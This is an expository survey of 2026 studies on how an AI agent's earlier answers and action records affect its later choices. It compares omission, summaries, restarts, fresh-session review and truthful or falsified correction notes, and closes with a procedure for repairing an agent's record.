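Once a test shows that an agent's past is distorting its choices, developers can change the model, for example by ablating a direction in its internal state or training it against inertia. They can also prompt it to reconsider by adding "Wait" after an answer. Most people who run agents have more control over the model's input. They can omit or shorten its earlier answers, restart from before the mistake, send the work to a fresh session for review, or keep the mistake in the record and add a correction. All of these can also destroy useful information, including the agent's only evidence of the changes it has made in the world.

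### Leaving out earlier answers

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*) tested the effect of omitting parts of the history in 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each with five to ten exchanges. Four models answered every user message after the first, using either the full history or one of four shorter versions. GPT-5 judged whether the shorter history had made the answer better or worse.

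| What the model saw | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of earlier answers | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages, with each answer replaced by "Response provided" | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| No history | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a generous standard here because it includes cases where the shorter history did significantly worse, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was at most 10 percentage points. Still, summaries and the previous exchange often matched the full history with about an eighth of the text.

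The earlier answers in this comparison came from the original chatbots, so their influence wasn't self-anchoring. A second version used each model's own earlier answers instead. Leaving these out helped GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, but lowered the quality of answers from Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study.

The effect of omitting a model's earlier answers depends largely on what the user asks next. About 36% of the later messages were new requests that needed no history, and on these, omitting the answers made little difference for Qwen3-4B or GPT-5.2. The rest were follow-ups, with concrete feedback (31%) or without it (33%). Some follow-ups, such as a request to shorten the second paragraph, require the model to see its earlier answer. Across all follow-ups, responses written without the earlier answers won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30%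 for GPT-5.2.

Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to decide when to omit. It estimates the probability *P* that the judge would prefer the answer written with the full history, then subtracts a penalty for length:

Score = *P* − λ × (length of earlier answers / average length)

The program keeps the earlier answers if the score reaches a chosen threshold. With GPT-5.2, this policy preserved over 99% of the performance of always keeping them while using 87% of the tokens, a modest saving. The classifier is weak, with an F1 score of only 0.61. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. The classifier also predicts which answer a judge will like rather than whether an earlier answer has misled the model.

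A separate check found evidence that earlier answers can mislead a model in this way. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with a different method, and the model kept a setting that belonged to the old one. A language model used as a judge found problems of this kind in 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, and found no remaining problems, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause. But the drop to zero overstates the benefit of replacing the answers, because they did not rerun the unedited conversations for comparison, and a judge can hardly find an error carried over from an answer that is no longer there.

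### What deletion and summaries lose

Deleting a failed action from an agent's record can make the agent repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 24 tool-using tasks. When the record kept failed calls and their error messages, 31% of failed calls were exact copies of an earlier failure. When the program deleted each failed call, the share rose to 80%, and task success did not improve. The model always chose the most probable token, so restoring the prompt from before the failure produced the same call again. Random sampling would weaken this effect.

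Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong reduced exact repeats to 16% but did not raise the success rate. The rate was 33% with the description and 42% with the ordinary record, a difference well within the uncertainty for 24 tasks. A description can record what went wrong without giving the model a string to copy, but the model still has to find a better action.

Summaries can also hurt performance on long tasks. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studied agents in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications such as email. Agents there can look up lost information again, but they still succeeded less often as the program allowed less context, and the decline was steeper on longer tasks. A follow-up, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), found that compression affected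 how reliably agents solved tasks more than whether they could solve them at all. Agents took extra steps, apparently to reconstruct what they had lost, and most of the severe damage occurred at a few points of compression. An evaluator who tests only an average summary could easily miss those points.

### Restarting from before the mistake

A restart discards the mistake and everything built on it, but keeps the earlier work. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies restarts to single stretches of reasoning. It defines a thinking trap as an early wrong assumption that later reasoning develops instead of revising. A language model given the correct answers found such traps in 89% of 484 failed attempts at mathematics problems.

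Their method trains a small model to read the reasoning so far and predict two things: where the trap begins, and the probability *p* that the reasoner will escape without help. The program then chooses among three responses:

- If *p* is at least 0.6, it lets the reasoning continue.
- If *p* is between 0.1 and 0.6, it deletes everything from the trap onwards and has the model continue from there.
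- If *p* is 0.1 or lower, it also makes the sampling more random or tells the model to rethink the problem from scratch.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and science problems.

| Model | Ordinary attempts | Adaptive restart |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6% | 79.2% |

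Only the 8B model gained much, and the largest model did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model's reasoning is often nearly right, so a restart can discard useful work.

Where the reasoning is cut has a clearer effect. When the program cut GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning at the trap, 17.5% of the new continuations reached the right answer, compared with 6.7% when it kept the trap and restarted from a later attempt at self-correction. Asking a model to check its work may therefore come too late if the bad assumption is still in its context.

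Adaptive restart used 31% more tokens than the ordinary attempts. Restarting at every detected trap used 54% more and was less accurate in both models. It is unclear whether using the extra tokens for more independent attempts and a majority vote would have worked better.

A reasoning trace is easy to rewind because it has changed nothing outside the prompt. Restarting an agent also requires restoring the files and databases it has altered, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Restoring the environment can still improve results. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the program was reset to a correct version before each one, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. Such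 a reset requires a correct version, which the owner of a real project usually doesn't have.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

Models tend to miss errors in their own output. Giving the finished work to the same model in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it, might avoid this problem. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted a false mathematical claim 83.3% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but only 3.3% of the time when it was in a user message, tool result or memory.

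*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh-session review on 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them under four conditions. Precision is the share of problems the model reported that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors it found.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
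| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004), but not detectably better than a single review (*p* = 0.26). The paper's first version had claimed an advantage over both. Song later found that 92% of the reported problems in one set of same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that created the results file. Song could not confirm that these were the model's own output and excluded them, after which the advantage over a single review was no longer significant.

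Even the remaining result is uncertain, because the model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh one. English might improve its reasoning, but the automatic scoring compared its comments with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have scored English reviews too low.

The extra review uses relatively few tokens, roughly 5,000 compared with more than 50,000 in a typical production session. But the reviewer isn't given the reason for the work. If it sees only the shop's order-tracking program, it can find a broken function, but it has no record that the shop asked for monthly reports by supplier. Including the request didn't improve the score here, perhaps because most planted errors were visible without it.

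A different model may find errors that a second fresh session misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The study reused the earlier experiment's materials and Claude reviews, including their incomplete records.

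### Correcting an error or hiding it

When an agent makes a mistake, a program that manages its record can add a correction or rewrite the record as though the mistake had never happened. Pakhomov and colleagues compared these edits in 319 paused runs of the grid-filling tasks, where the grid still held an agent's wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued every run from four versions of the record:

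- **Original:** the record of the mistake, with some padding to control for length.
- **Falsified:** the same record, rewritten to show the agent entering the correct value successfully.
- **Truthful note:** the original record plus a message that identified the mistake, gave the correct value and pointed out that the grid still held the wrong one.
- **Neutral note:** the original record plus an uninformative message of the same length.

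The score, called recovery, is the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually three, that held the right value at the end. A square with a wrong value counted as unfinished.

| Record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% |
| Falsified | 43.7% |
| Neutral note | 50.6% |
| Truthful note | 65.8% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 points over the neutral note (interval 12.5 to 18.0), while falsifying the record lowered it by 6.4 points (4.0 to 8.9). Both edits showed the model the same correct value, so if the model had simply copied that value, it would have done better with the falsified record than with the original. It may have done worse because the falsified record marked the square as finished, leaving the model no reason to return to it. That can't be the whole explanation, since 4.1 points of the loss came from squares not mentioned in the edit.

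The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of honesty. The correction arrived in a user message, while the false claim was in the agent's own action, and the role effect in *The Self-Correction Illusion* would favour the user message. That message also included a statement that work remained. To separate these influences, an evaluator could also test a false note in a user message and a truthful correction in the agent's own turn.

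The note helped mainly by supplying the answer. In separate runs, Pakhomov and colleagues found that the full note raised recovery by 16.5 points over the original record, and a note with only the correct value raised it by 11.7. A note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no detectable effect. Someone managing a real agent often knows that a step was wrong before knowing what would have been right, so they should expect a smaller gain than 15 points.

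About three quarters of the benefit came from the square the note named. In the 47 runs where that square wasn't scored, the note seemed to help GPT-5.5 and harm Claude Sonnet 5.

*BenchTrace* (2026) gives another reason to explain an error rather than just point to it. Agents that correctly detected, located and diagnosed a failure were better at avoiding it later, but correctly locating it was by itself associated with doing worse. These are correlations, and agents that can diagnose a failure may be better at avoiding it anyway.

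### When the record and the world disagree

The grid experiment changed the record but kept the world the same. Pakhomov and colleagues varied both in AppWorld. In each of 65 kinds of task, they paused an agent just after its first successful change to an application's database, such as saving a draft email. They then made four versions of the situation. The record contained either the original success receipt or an error message saying that no data had changed, and the database either included the change or didn't. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued every version twice, for a total of 1,040 runs.

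| Receipt in the record | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |
| Effect of the success receipt | −16.9 points | +10.4 points |

The interaction measures how much the effect of a success receipt depends on the world:

(48.9 − 38.5) − (28.5 − 45.4) = 10.4 + 16.9 = 27.3 points

Its 97.5% confidence interval runs from 14.2 to 41.5. In the table, agents succeeded in about 47% of runs with true receipts, which matched the database, and 33% of runs with false ones. The two versions with true receipts differed by only 3.5 points, so a failed step did little harm as long as the agent had an accurate record of it.

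The two kinds of false receipt cause different problems. Suppose the shop's agent tries to record a customer's order. If the receipt falsely reports success, the agent may move on without the order being recorded. If it falsely reports failure, the agent may enter the order twice. In the experiment's tasks where the paused step had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same entry again in 51% of runs with a false failure receipt, compared with 4% with a true success receipt.

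Agents didn't trust the receipts completely. When given a success receipt, they repeated the original request in 53% of runs if the change was missing from the database and in 10% if it was present. They must often have noticed the state of the database, but checking didn't fully protect them.

The interaction appeared in most of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues eventually tested, and it was clearly positive in six at the stricter 97.5% level. Estimates ranged from 2 points for GPT-4o mini, which could be due to chance, to 62 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

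Some of the 27 points may come from the wording of the receipts rather than from whether they were true. Every failure receipt was the same error message, which stated that no data had changed, while success receipts varied and sometimes included useful details such as the draft's identification number. When the researchers varied the record and the world independently in the grid-filling tasks, the interaction was only 3.9 points (0.6 to 7.2). The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

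In that grid experiment, rewriting the record to make it clean still produced no detectable gain after someone had repaired the world, with an estimated change of −1.6 points (−4.3 to 1.0). None of these experiments tested a complete system for summarising or handing over an agent's work, which would change far more than one receipt or note.

### Choosing and checking a remedy

This evidence favours making the record more accurate before making it shorter or cleaner. For the shop's agent, the procedure could be:

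1. **Check the world.** Inspect the database and files directly, and compare them with the record. Repair any damage if possible. If not, the record should state what is still wrong.
2. **Keep evidence of what happened.** Preserve test results, receipts, failed approaches and promises to other people. Shorten repetitive text, but keep a description of each failure so that the agent doesn't rediscover it.
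3. **Mark invalid assumptions.** Leave the original decision visible and add what was wrong with it, what replaces it and what work remains. If nobody knows the right answer yet, the note should say so.
4. **Restart or review if the influence remains.** Go back to before the bad assumption or use a fresh session, and pass on the facts from the first three steps.
5. **Rerun the original paired test.** Apply the remedy to both versions of the record, using the same decision points, scoring rule and number of repeats as before.

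The last step depends on restoring each paused run correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted agent whose tools failed at random, restoring 24 saved states five times each. The copies of each state always matched one another, but they diverged from the uninterrupted run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had omitted the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed the differences. The final scores were the same in every case, so checking scores alone would not have revealed the fault.

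A smaller effect in the paired test isn't enough to show that the remedy works, because deleting everything would also make the two versions alike. The evaluator should also include cases where the agent ought to keep its earlier choice. The tested and untested database recommendations described earlier would provide one such case. The invented figures below show how often the agent might keep the recommended design under each remedy, assuming it chooses documents half the time when it has no recommendation.

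| Remedy | Untested recommendation | Tested recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 85% |
| Delete earlier answers and test results | 50% | 50% |
| Keep the results and mark untested claims | 55% | 85% |

Deletion removes the unjustified preference for documents, but it makes the agent ignore a test it has already run. The annotated record removes most of that preference, and the agent still responds to the test. The evaluator should also check that the agent keeps the old database when replacing it would take more work than it saves.
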